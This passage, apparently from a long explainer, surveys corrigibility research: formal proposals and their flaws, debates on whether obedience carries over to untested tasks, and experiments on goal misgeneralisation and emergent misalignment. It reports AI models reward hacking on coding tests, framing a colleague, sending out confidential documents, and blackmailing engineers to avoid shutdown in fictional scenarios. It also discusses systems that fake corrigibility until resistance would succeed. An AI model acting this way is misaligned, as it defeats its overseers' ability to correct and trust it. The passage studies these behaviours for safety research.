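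Harms regards obedience, caution, openness and low impact as results of this one aim, which he thinks is simpler than human values and so easier to convey. He also hoped that if an AI learned the aim imperfectly, its operators could still correct it. An AI that mostly wants to be correctable might notice itself working out how to get around its operators, leave them a note and shut itself down, and they could then improve it. An AI that had learned a slightly wrong version of human values would not have this reason to help its operators correct it.

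To make the aim precise, Harms wrote a formula for how much power a person has. It takes how well things go by the person's values when the person acts on them, and subtracts how well things go by those same values when the person acts on randomly chosen values instead. An AI that maximised the difference was supposed to make people's choices matter.

About a year later, Harms announced that the formula was badly wrong. The subtracted term covers cases in which a person's actions match the values they actually hold, so an AI can raise its score by making those cases as bad as possible. In real life, people's actions usually match their values, so the formula rewards an AI that would ruin the real world while obeying only in imagined cases where actions and values differ. Harms kept it only as a cautionary tale. No other researcher who read the work seemed to have noticed the error, though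 he said few had examined the mathematics.

He also became less confident about near misses. An AI may behave *almost* correctably but have a design that can never become fully correctable, so that the next improvement requires a nearly new system. The visible faults that guide improvement may also disappear well before the underlying problem does, as when an engine stops rattling although the damaged part is still inside. Engineers can usually detect the damage by running the engine under load, but nobody can test an AGI that way if failure would be irreversible.

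Harms still considers corrigibility the best available target for anyone who insists on building AGI, though he would prefer that people didn't build it yet. He told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work on the proposal had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it. There is also no proof that the proposal would succeed, because it lacks a working formula.

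### Ranking obedience above the task

Other researchers have kept the task as a goal and changed how it combines with correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives a recipe for turning a goal into one that makes the agent accept updates. The new goal rewards the agent for accepting an update as though it could have rejected it without penalty, so the agent gains nothing by resisting. The main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible for every original goal of a certain basic kind. Under a further condition, the agent also acts as it did before when nobody asks for an update. It may perform better, since it no longer puts effort into protecting its goal. This is a stronger performance guarantee than utility indifference could provide, though it concerns an ideal agent that has fully acquired the new goal.

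In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) first argued that no single reward function can meet all five requirements of the shutdown problem across all environments of the following kind. The agent can switch itself off and receive zero reward from then on, or tamper with its own reward to make it permanently higher, and the reward mistakenly gives positive scores to some catastrophes.

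Nayebi's solution uses five scores: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. Low impact is a version of Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation. The agent adds up the weighted scores, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a breach of safety. For example, let the task score range from −10 to +10, and suppose any side effect counts for at least half a point on the impact scale. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy his conditions. Acting without approval instead of waiting loses 146 points, while the most the agent could gain in return from truthfulness, impact and the task is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145.

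Nayebi proved that in a single round, the best policy for this agent is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone and tell the truth. Most of this follows from the scoring, which gives the largest reward for waiting. The proof rules out interference from the lower scores, but engineers still have to measure truthfulness and impact correctly.

Correctability doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi showed that an agent can meet the safety requirements and still do more harm than good. To rule this out, he assumed that the human switches the agent off whenever the human's information suggests the action is worse than stopping. In the upload example, the operators would have to make that judgment about every step in the design of a machine they couldn't have invented.

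His theorem for many rounds allows for scores that the agent has learned imperfectly, but its assumptions are restrictive. The safety margins must exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor, which is the weight the agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. As stated, the conditions can be met only if the discount factor is below one-ninth. (One margin is smaller than the fourth weight, while the quantity it must exceed involves a sum of more than four times that weight.) Such an agent hardly cares about later rounds, so it could behave badly in them and barely lower its score. For this reason, the bound on failure is weak. With a discount factor of 0.05, it multiplies the total error by more than 500 billion over ten rounds. The theorem therefore guarantees very little about a long project unless the learned scores are almost perfect.

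Nayebi also considered an agent that somebody has tampered with. He proved that no general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if a certain computer program eventually stops running, which no procedure can determine for all programs. The operators could still prove something about a particular system they had designed to be checkable. Nayebi showed that checking becomes feasible if they look only a limited number of steps ahead, but a task AGI could behave well for all those steps and fail on the next.

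## What must carry over from safe training to an untested task

A pivotal-act plan works only if the system's skill and good behaviour both carry over from training to a job it has never done. Suppose the operators have built a system that paints cars, makes burritos and stops whenever they press the button, and it has done so thousands of times. They now ask it to invent a device for uploading human minds, or to do some other job large enough to end the acute risk period. For this, the system has to be more capable than anything they have used before, and it may for the first time be able to resist them successfully. Researchers call such a difference between training and later use a distribution shift.

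### Six assumptions and the evidence for each

1. *The system's skill reaches the new task.* Nobody can afford a million failed attempts at inventing a brain scanner, so the system has to learn on cheaper jobs and apply what it learned. The operators could hold back some hard engineering projects from training and see whether the system can do them. This is the easiest assumption to test and the least dangerous one to get wrong, since a system without the skill simply fails to build the scanner. Even so, rivals may notice the attempt.
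2. *The task still means what the operators meant.* "Upload this person with as little error as possible" has to keep its meaning for a machine unlike anything in the training examples. Evidence would come from new cases, chosen by people who had no part in the training, in which the intended concept and its likeliest substitutes give different answers.
3. *The restraints hold when the system searches harder.* A penalty for side effects might work while the system considers a hundred plans and break when it considers a billion, because one of the billion exploits a flaw in the penalty. The operators could increase the search step by step on harmless jobs, while measuring some side effects that they had left out of the penalty. If those rise while the penalty stays low, the restraint is failing.
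4. *The system accepts correction even when it could resist successfully.* A weak system may obey only because resistance is pointless. The operators could stage an opportunity, by making the system believe that it can disable its button when it can't. If it tries, they have learned something important. If it doesn't, it may have recognised the trap. A proof would be better, but the formal results so far cover only idealised agents.
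5. *These properties survive learning and self-modification.* A long project teaches the system things that its makers don't know, and it may build tools or successors along the way. The operators could run long practice projects, repeat all the earlier tests at the end, and also test whatever the system has built.
6. *All of this holds on the first critical try.* This is Yudkowsky's term for the first time an AI runs at a level where people could not survive a failure of alignment and correct it. By definition, nobody can observe it in advance. The closest substitute is a record of predictions. Before running each more capable version, researchers would write down how it will behave in tests they have never tried, and then count how often they were right.

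If each of the first five assumptions had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be only a 59% chance that all five held. In practice they are linked. A system that really aims to stay correctable would probably respect its other limits too, while a system that wanted to escape might fake several of these properties at once. The worst case is that only the first assumption holds, because the system then has the skill to change the world and nothing to keep it to its task.

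The critical try may also come earlier than the operators intend. Yudkowsky counts a system as dangerous once it could build nanotechnology, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to combine the ingredients. Such a system could cause a disaster during a practice task. He compares the system to a nuclear reactor, which is safe only as long as its design prevents a meltdown.

### What 3,000 clean trials can show

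Suppose the operators run 3,000 practice jobs and nothing goes wrong. If the system failed once in every 1,000 jobs, the chance of a clean record would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The operators can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But this calculation assumes that every job, including the one they care about, comes from the same pool. If the practice jobs were all cars, the clean record is good evidence about the next car but very weak evidence about the first brain scanner.

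Suppose a system is treacherous, meaning that it resists only when resistance would succeed. If resistance would have failed in all 3,000 jobs, this system will have the same perfect record as a corrigible one. Operators who thought before the trials that their system was 20% likely to be treacherous and 80% likely to be corrigible should therefore keep the same estimates afterwards. The trials do rule out cruder faults. A system that disobeyed at random in 1% of jobs would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing them all.

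Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, but he accepts the worry behind this example. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he grants that above some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would behave well in training because this would let them keep their influence over the world.

More trials help if the dangerous conditions are merely rare. If those conditions turn up by chance in one practice job in 10,000, then 3,000 jobs have a 74% chance of missing them, and 30,000 jobs have only a 5% chance. But the operators most need to know how the system behaves when it has real power over the world, and they deliberately withhold that power in the practice jobs. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody can train an AI by letting it kill its operators and then correcting it. Training has to happen where even a hostile system could do little harm, so the system must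 have much less power in training than it will have during the pivotal act.

Yudkowsky raised this problem in his 2016 exchange with Christiano on Arbital about learning to paint cars safely. If toy systems went wrong, he wrote, Christiano could say that better prediction would fix them, and Christiano might be right, but the world might end first. If the toy systems did well on tests that resembled their training, Christiano might expect a superhuman system to handle greater differences too. Yudkowsky would answer, "But you're not testing the mission-critical part of the assumption."

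Toy tests are therefore more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. If a restraint breaks in a small video game, nobody should rely on it in a pivotal act. If it holds, the operators still need a reason to think that whatever made it hold will also be present during the pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought the operators would need to understand, at an abstract level, why the system behaves as it does. He suspected he and Christiano disagreed about how much people's survival depends on that understanding.

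### Why skill might carry over further than obedience

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that the first assumption is likely to hold and the others are likely to fail. His argument starts from a difference between beliefs and goals. A system with false beliefs about chemistry will make wrong predictions, and training will correct whatever produced them. The same good habits of reasoning help in chemistry, engineering and psychology, so training in each field reinforces them.

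A system's goals aren't corrected in this way. Two goals can fit the training equally well, as with the strawberry and the button press, and no chemistry experiment will fail because the system has the wrong one. Yudkowsky also thought that general intelligence has a fairly simple core that training can find, and that alignment doesn't. He concluded that once skill begins to carry over to distant problems, it will carry over further than alignment does.

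Yudkowsky thought corrigibility was especially fragile because good reasoning works against it. A system that has learned the general rules of arithmetic could then be taught, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. It might give that answer on every practice test, but when it has to add 222 and 223, or halve 555, the general rules conflict with the exception. He expected the same trouble in a system that has learned both to plan well and to accept shutdown, since nearly every plan goes better if the planner keeps running.

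The alternative is a sovereign with goals so good that it never needs correcting. Yudkowsky thought this was even less likely to work on a first try, because human values are too complicated to teach to the first AGI.

The arithmetic example assumes that good reasoning leads a system to avoid shutdown just as correct addition leads to 444, which his critics dispute. The assumption holds if the system's only goals are distant results, but a system whose goal is to follow its present instructions makes no mistake in reasoning when it stops as instructed.

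Yudkowsky also expected many problems to appear too late for anyone to practise solving them. Greater intelligence is itself a distribution shift because it gives a system new options and probably new ways of thinking. Deliberate deception of the trainers, for example, should appear only in fairly capable systems. If it arises about midway through the order in which problems with superintelligence appear, half of those problems will first show up in systems that may already be deceiving their trainers.

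A real opportunity to overpower the operators would come even later. Researchers could stage a toy version of it and train the system not to take it, but Yudkowsky expected this to produce only a shallow patch. If the system's abilities then rose quickly, many such patches might fail at about the same time. These are forecasts, and the figure of one half depends on a guess about where deception comes in the order.

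### Evolution and the "sharp left turn"

Yudkowsky and Soares often support this argument with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves in later generations, which biologists measure as inclusive genetic fitness. It produced people who get hungry and enjoy sex, rather than people who aim to maximise their genetic fitness. In the conditions our ancestors lived in, the result was much the same, but when people became clever enough to invent contraception, they used it. Their skills still carried over well to new conditions, and people landed on the Moon even though none of their ancestors had survived by being good at rocket engineering.

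In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that AI will follow a similar course. He expected that a system will at some point generalise well enough to master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, perhaps without specific training for its most impressive feats. He called this the "sharp left turn" and expected the system's alignment to fail when it happens.

Soares illustrated this with a fictional team, OpenMind. The team trains AIs in video games and finds that they readily pursue objectives described in English. It also trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The team decides that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. Its training not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely still holds, because accurate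 beliefs are useful for almost any purpose. But staying in the game is also useful for almost any purpose, so its training to let people remove it no longer holds.

Soares's argument does not require the system to redesign itself. People outdid chimpanzees without being able to rewire their own brains. He did not think the problem was beyond human science, and he asked for less than perfection, following Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He complained that hardly anyone was working on the hard part, and in a follow-up post he explained why he thought current research proposals neglected it.

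Soares's prediction is hard to test before it matters. He said that good answers to moral questions from AIs would not reassure him. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AIs pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't say which levels. He admitted that most of the early evidence he expected was already available, so doubters would probably remain unconvinced until it was too late. He called this inconvenient, but it is also a reason to be less confident in the prediction than he was.

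Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, describes what might cause such a turn. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody has given them new data. They produce ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them. When people did this on a large scale, they changed their own living conditions by inventing things that had played no part in their evolution, such as birth control, ice cream and video games. Their method of finding good ideas still worked in the new conditions, but their old desires now led to different behaviour. A task AGI might go through the same process while inventing a brain scanner, even without further training.

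### Objections to the evolution analogy

Human evolution is a single case, and it differs from AI training in many ways. A commenter under Soares's post observed that any solution to alignment will use at least one of these differences, so we can't tell from the analogy alone which proposals will fail. The same commenter questioned whether skill in science and the determined pursuit of goals must develop together, even if they have the same underlying structure. Matter and energy are equivalent too, but a civilisation can learn to harness huge amounts of energy without learning to make huge amounts of matter.

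Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. An AI that learns from human writing, by contrast, picks up concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in its training. It may still fail to care about them, but its trainers can at least target concepts it already has.

Trainers can also look ahead and change their methods, which natural selection can't do. Christiano therefore thought animal breeding was a better comparison. He expected that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would very likely have both traits across the whole present range of human ability. If the cleverest of these friendly people then carefully ran the breeding programme, he thought it might not break down until far beyond that range. This too is a thought experiment, and animal breeders have not had to deal with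 animals that fake the traits they are bred for.

Kaj Sotala argues that fitness measures how strongly selection acts and is not a target of selection. Biologists usually measure a gene variant's fitness against other variants in the same species, so the standard shifts when the climate changes or a new variant appears. On this view, it makes little sense to say that people were supposed to maximise fitness and failed. The objection weakens the comparison with an AI that has a fixed training goal, but people's desires still led to new behaviour in new conditions.

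Another critic, Quintin Pope, attributes the sudden rise of human ability to culture. As Byrnes summarises the argument, people pass on far more knowledge than other animals do, and language models already take in knowledge on a human scale, so AI should not repeat our ancestors' sudden jump. Byrnes replies that passing on ideas is only part of progress. AIs that could also judge new ideas and keep building on the good ones might still go far beyond what people know.

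Some people who share Soares's fear don't rely on evolution. Ronny Fernandez wrote that the analogy only illustrated the fear and had not convinced him of it. He thought that being an ideal agent takes few words to describe, while human values and corrigibility take many, so a search for capable minds is much more likely to find the former than the latter. The objections about biology don't apply to that argument, but it depends on how AI training searches, and the length of a description in words is a poor guide to that.

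### Copying a strawberry

Yudkowsky's strawberry test combines the demands on skill, direction and restraint. The AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not necessarily their molecules, and then do nothing else. Soares explains the purpose of each part. Copying a strawberry cell by cell requires a very capable AI. If it makes strawberries and not something else, its makers have shown that they can direct it. If it then does nothing, it is either corrigible or has a very good grasp of what people mean by doing nothing.

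Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation, suspected that the test was harder than the problem people need to solve. An AI that cared about human life might fail it, because 1.8 people die every second while the AI stands by. He also thought that copying a strawberry was a very unnatural thing to want, and that even someone with a deep understanding of human motivation would struggle to raise a person whose main aim was to copy a single strawberry. He expected it to be far easier to build an AGI that makes lots of dogs, since we know from people that minds can come to care about dogs.

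He had a further doubt about the instruction to stop. Training builds habits of thought that lead a system to plan how to make its first strawberry. The same habits will probably lead it to plan a second, and to realize that it can't make a second if somebody switches it off. Turner expected this difficulty even if the task was to breed one puppy.

Another commenter thought MIRI had chosen the wrong approach by combining a narrow task with corrigibility, which nobody had defined well. The commenter proposed having the AI learn its user's preferences directly, which MIRI considered harder.

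These are good reasons not to use the strawberry test as a general measure of alignment, because an AI could be good for people and still fail it. But they are little reassurance to anyone who wants a task AGI, which has to finish one job and stop. If Turner is right about the puppy, the third and fourth assumptions are doubtful even for small, natural tasks.

### Learning from failures before the critical try

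Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that they can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can build toy models of alignment failures, set standards for understanding the inside of an AI and see that they don't yet meet them, and work on open theoretical questions. Christiano expects this work to teach them a lot, even though nothing will force a company to wait for the answers before it builds AGI.

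He also doubts that there will be one enormous distribution shift. Developers keep training a system as it gradually becomes more capable, so they can learn from each version what to correct before the next. He doesn't expect a system to hide its abilities until it can build nanotechnology, because developers keep selecting for systems that do impressive things and would pass over one that held back. By the time any AI could build nanotechnology, people would have seen other AIs do things only slightly less impressive.

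Christiano answers the claim that half of the problems will appear only after AIs can deceive their trainers. He argues that researchers can study deception early because they already know about it. If they can't solve it, they are in deep trouble whatever other problems exist, but once they do, they can study the remaining problems in systems that no longer deceive them. The number of later problems therefore has little effect on the overall chance of success. The argument works if a solution to deception keeps working as systems improve and leaves researchers enough time to solve the other problems.

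Christiano predicts that developers will combine abilities trained on small tasks, which also weakens the first assumption as Yudkowsky states it. A system may not need to generalize from painting cars to building nanotechnology if each part of the work resembles something in its training, even if the project as a whole does not.

He doesn't think any of this makes people safe. He agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI learns how the world works more reliably than it learns a habit such as being nice. He also agrees that companies could sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, and that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of revision.

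His reply is most convincing for AIs that do ordinary work for years while people watch, correct and replace them. A project that keeps its AGI in a laboratory and then uses it once for a pivotal act would have much less experience with it. Gradual training could keep the last increase in ability small, but the system's opportunities would still grow sharply if the act suddenly gave it control of new technology.

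The same dispute continues in the comments under Byrnes's review. One commenter was optimistic because AI abilities had scaled fairly smoothly, which lets developers learn from each generation and add whatever was missing to the training of the next. The commenter made an exception for AIs that improve themselves without human involvement. Someone replied that this amounted to predicting no sharp left turn because none had happened yet, but admitted that this reading was uncharitable. Smooth increases so far are evidence against a theory that predicts a jump soon, but much weaker evidence against one that predicts a jump at an unknown level of ability.

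### Ngo's case for intelligence without ambition

In a written debate in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI would be very hard. But Ngo thought that people might not have to, because AIs could help them solve the problem before any AI wanted to take over the world.

He argued that people are a misleading guide to how intelligence relates to ambition. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and gained from seeking power over one another, but evolution hardly shaped them for science. An AI that trains mainly on mathematics, prediction and answering questions might therefore become better than people at understanding the world while remaining much less inclined to pursue large goals in it.

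For example, an AI might be excellent at experiments that last a few hours or days but lose track of what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to work for that long. Yudkowsky agreed that such limits were a sensible precaution, but he expected AIs to generalize past them. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens that could handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold increase, and would have been only a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

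Ngo also thought that obedience could be as natural a goal for an AI as making paperclips. He expected that rewarding it across a large amount of data would make it about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes act against that instinct, so he called this only a good starting point. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness, which people don't have. Ngo answered that our ancestors couldn't understand genetic fitness. Yudkowsky replied that heavy training for one thing still tends to produce motives that only correlate with it.

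Yudkowsky conceded that it was plausible people could build a superhuman theorem prover without goals in the world, and he would have turned to that research at once if proofs alone could save anyone. Science seemed much more dangerous to him, because it requires a model of the real world, and designing experiments requires planning. Ngo replied that an AI can have a little of this ability without having a lot. Yudkowsky cared less about how much of it an AI had than about whether the machinery for it was there at all.

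Ngo's proposed pivotal act was a breakthrough in alignment research, which fits his argument better than uploading minds or burning GPUs does. Those tasks require planning over a long time in a world full of obstacles, and his safer AI would lack that ability. Yudkowsky thought alignment research wasn't safe either, because an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail to do it.

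### How alien an AI's motives may safely be

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training methods will produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives, and that those drives will lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in an essay written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He thinks the drives may well be strange, but doubts that their strangeness is enough to cause catastrophe.

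Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign would need almost exactly the right goals, because a small error in a long-term goal can ruin the result if an AI pushes that goal as far as it will go. He wants AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to go rogue, which he thinks leaves more room for error. For example, one AI might stay safe partly because it won't lie to gain power. Another might have a slightly different concept, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", that leads to the same behaviour as honesty in training. The two concepts differ in some odd cases, but they may well agree in the cases where lying would help the AI take over.

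Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. An image classifier can make mistakes that no person would make and still label most new photographs correctly. Producing the most cat-like image possible is a harsher test of its concept of a cat, because the search for an extreme will find any flaw. Carlsmith thinks that turning down rogue options is more like labelling a photograph. He notes that people have argued for the "fragility of value", but he has seen no comparable argument for a "fragility of corrigibility". Such an argument would have to show that a small change in an AI's motives probably leads to a grab for power, even when its behaviour in training and testing stays the same.

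This also bears on the example of 222 + 222 = 555. Carlsmith wants an AI to check whether an action follows its instructions *now*, rather than maximise how often it follows instructions over its lifetime. Such an AI would shut down when its operators told it to, even though it would then follow no more instructions. It would not need to treat shutdown as an exception.

He also doubts that the step from safe to dangerous situations has to be huge. Developers could increase an AI's abilities while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also limit its opportunities to go rogue and penalize failed attempts, so that a slight wish for power might not be enough to make it act.

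Carlsmith lists several ways this could fail. Many useful AIs will have to pursue long-term results on somebody's instructions, and an AI that won't lie may find a way to take power without lying. An AI that gives too little weight to the rule against going rogue will break it when it stands to gain enough, while one that gives the rule too much weight may become too cautious to be useful. Unlike a cat classifier, an AI of this kind might also be scheming, and strange motives make any AI's behaviour harder to predict. He says the standard of reliability has to be far higher for an AI that could destroy the world than for one that labels pictures.

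He has in mind AIs of intermediate ability that would do a lot of safety research under supervision. If a few copies went rogue on unusual inputs, people could use the many other copies to help deal with them. For full superintelligence, he wants researchers to find a way to build AI that doesn't depend on strange drives. The pivotal-act plan allows less room for error than the use he describes, because it gives one system the power to change the world before anyone has seen how it behaves with that power.

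## What experiments on current models show about carry-over

### Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers first showed in video games that an agent can keep its skill in a new situation and still pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned points, 10 of them, only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation.

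A success rate can hide the problem. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues reduced the problem by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, which made the agent much more likely to go for it.

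In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. A task AGI could learn to gather resources in the same way, even if no one had rewarded it for having them.

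As an agent becomes more skilled, it can also end up in situations it wasn't trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most of its worlds and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and it could never recover because none grew back. Of the game experiments, this one is the closest to a pivotal act, because the agent's new ability changed the world before training could correct its goal.

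These agents were tiny and started without any human concept of a coin or a forest. The experiments prove that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal, but we can't infer from them how often large language models will go wrong in this way.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Large language models do start with human concepts, and in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that this can cause training on a narrow task to affect a model's behavior elsewhere. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on examples of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

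In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery and Ponzi schemes when asked for quick ways to make money. A reasoning model, o3-mini, also became misaligned when the researchers rewarded it for producing bad answers without ever showing it any.

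The model seems to learn what kind of character it is playing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. The paper also identifies a pattern of internal activity, present before the extra training, that carries the broad misbehaviour. Blocking this pattern during training cut the rate of misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without the extra training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

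Carry-over is a problem for anyone who hopes to train a system for one job without changing the rest of its behaviour. The operators of a task AGI might reward it for a trick that seems harmless in context, and so change how it behaves towards them. A possible remedy is to look for the pattern inside the model before relying on its behaviour.

The effect has limits. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 examples of good behaviour to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause misalignment, although artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. Much of this research also measures how models answer questions, not what they would do with real power.

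Operators can't rely on a model to tell them whether it has changed. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained versions of a model on six kinds of bad behaviour. Some versions described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned AIs.

### Cheating that spreads to other conduct

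Although developers don't normally train models on deliberately bad advice, they do reward them for passing tests. A model may find a way to pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Wang and colleagues examined reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) produced a stronger effect at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, and gave it hints about how to cheat, for example by making the program quit before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one in which the model could frame a colleague for breaking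 financial rules to expand its own role.

The researchers prevented this by adding a sentence to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but it scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The idea behind this method, called inoculation prompting, is that the model no longer takes its cheating as evidence that it is bad. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

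Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model in advance by having it read about 56,000 artificial documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and repair weaknesses. After reading them, the model praised reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But once it had gone through the same training, it was more misaligned than models that had not read the documents. On a combined measure, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

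The plan assumes that a system's good properties survive further learning. In this case, a model passed a wide range of tests of its beliefs, but the results were misleading about what it would learn next. The evidence comes from one model and a handful of runs, and the model's score on one of the misconduct tests had already worsened before it learned to cheat. Still, the builders of a task AGI would face the same problem whenever a long project taught the system something new.

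### Good behaviour that also carries over

Other experiments show good behaviour spreading to situations unlike those in training. Anthropic had found that AI models, including its own Claude models, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training models not to do this, using three tests that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

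Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. This reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave the AI's ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%. The most efficient method used conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical problem and the AI gave careful advice. The AI had no tools and nothing to decide for itself in these conversations, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of near copies of the tests.

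Training a model on near copies of a safety test can make the test results misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not practised on those training scenarios. Operators who rehearsed a task AGI on jobs closely resembling their safety tests could be falsely reassured in the same way.

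Some developers also write down the character they want. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other values during the present stage of AI development. This is close to the corrigibility MIRI wanted, though MIRI was looking for a mathematical guarantee rather than a written instruction. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which targeted the test scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The researchers tested the constitution as a whole, so we can't tell from these figures how much the priority on oversight contributed.

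OpenAI added a small amount of training aimed directly at similar traits, including honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*). The resulting model outperformed an equal-compute baseline on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved conduct in other fields.

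The model was also harder to push into bad behaviour, both with hostile prompts and with harmful training. The operators of a task AGI would want good traits to last, but if they had instilled a slightly wrong trait, it might be just as hard to remove.

Not every attempt worked. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained models about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents showing AIs that behaved either well or badly. The choice of documents affected the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about similar stories. But when the models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, the tests found no significant average difference between training on the good documents, the bad ones or none at all. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because OpenAI used different documents and deliberately left out safety training afterwards. Together, the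 two results suggest that the content of the documents and the training that follows both matter a great deal.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give a reason why in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They taught two models about different written specifications, then gave both the same examples of good behaviour. The models ended up with different values. The examples fit more than one principle, like the strawberries on the pedestal in Arbital's thought experiment, and the specification helped determine which one each model learned. This is evidence for the assumption that a task can keep its meaning outside the training examples.

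A model that improves on one measure can also get worse on another. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), training a small open model on a written constitution cut its harmful answers to disguised requests from 8.1% to at most 1.4%. Its rate of lying on factual questions fell at first but returned almost to the original level in the last stage of training. Two of the trained versions also sent confidential documents to an outside address in a test where the original model had declined to.

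*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) draws a distinction that fits that last failure. Good behaviour may have to carry over both to new situations and to new equipment, such as tools and long-running programs. Training can succeed in conversation and fail once the model can act. Kutasov and colleagues diagnosed the blackmail in much the same way, since nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. They reduced the problem partly by adding tool descriptions to those conversations, even though the model never needed the tools.

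Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 0% on these misconduct tests. Kutasov and colleagues warned that this result applies only to the scenarios they ran, and that Anthropic's audits could not yet rule out situations where the model would choose catastrophic action on its own.

### Covert actions and models that notice the test

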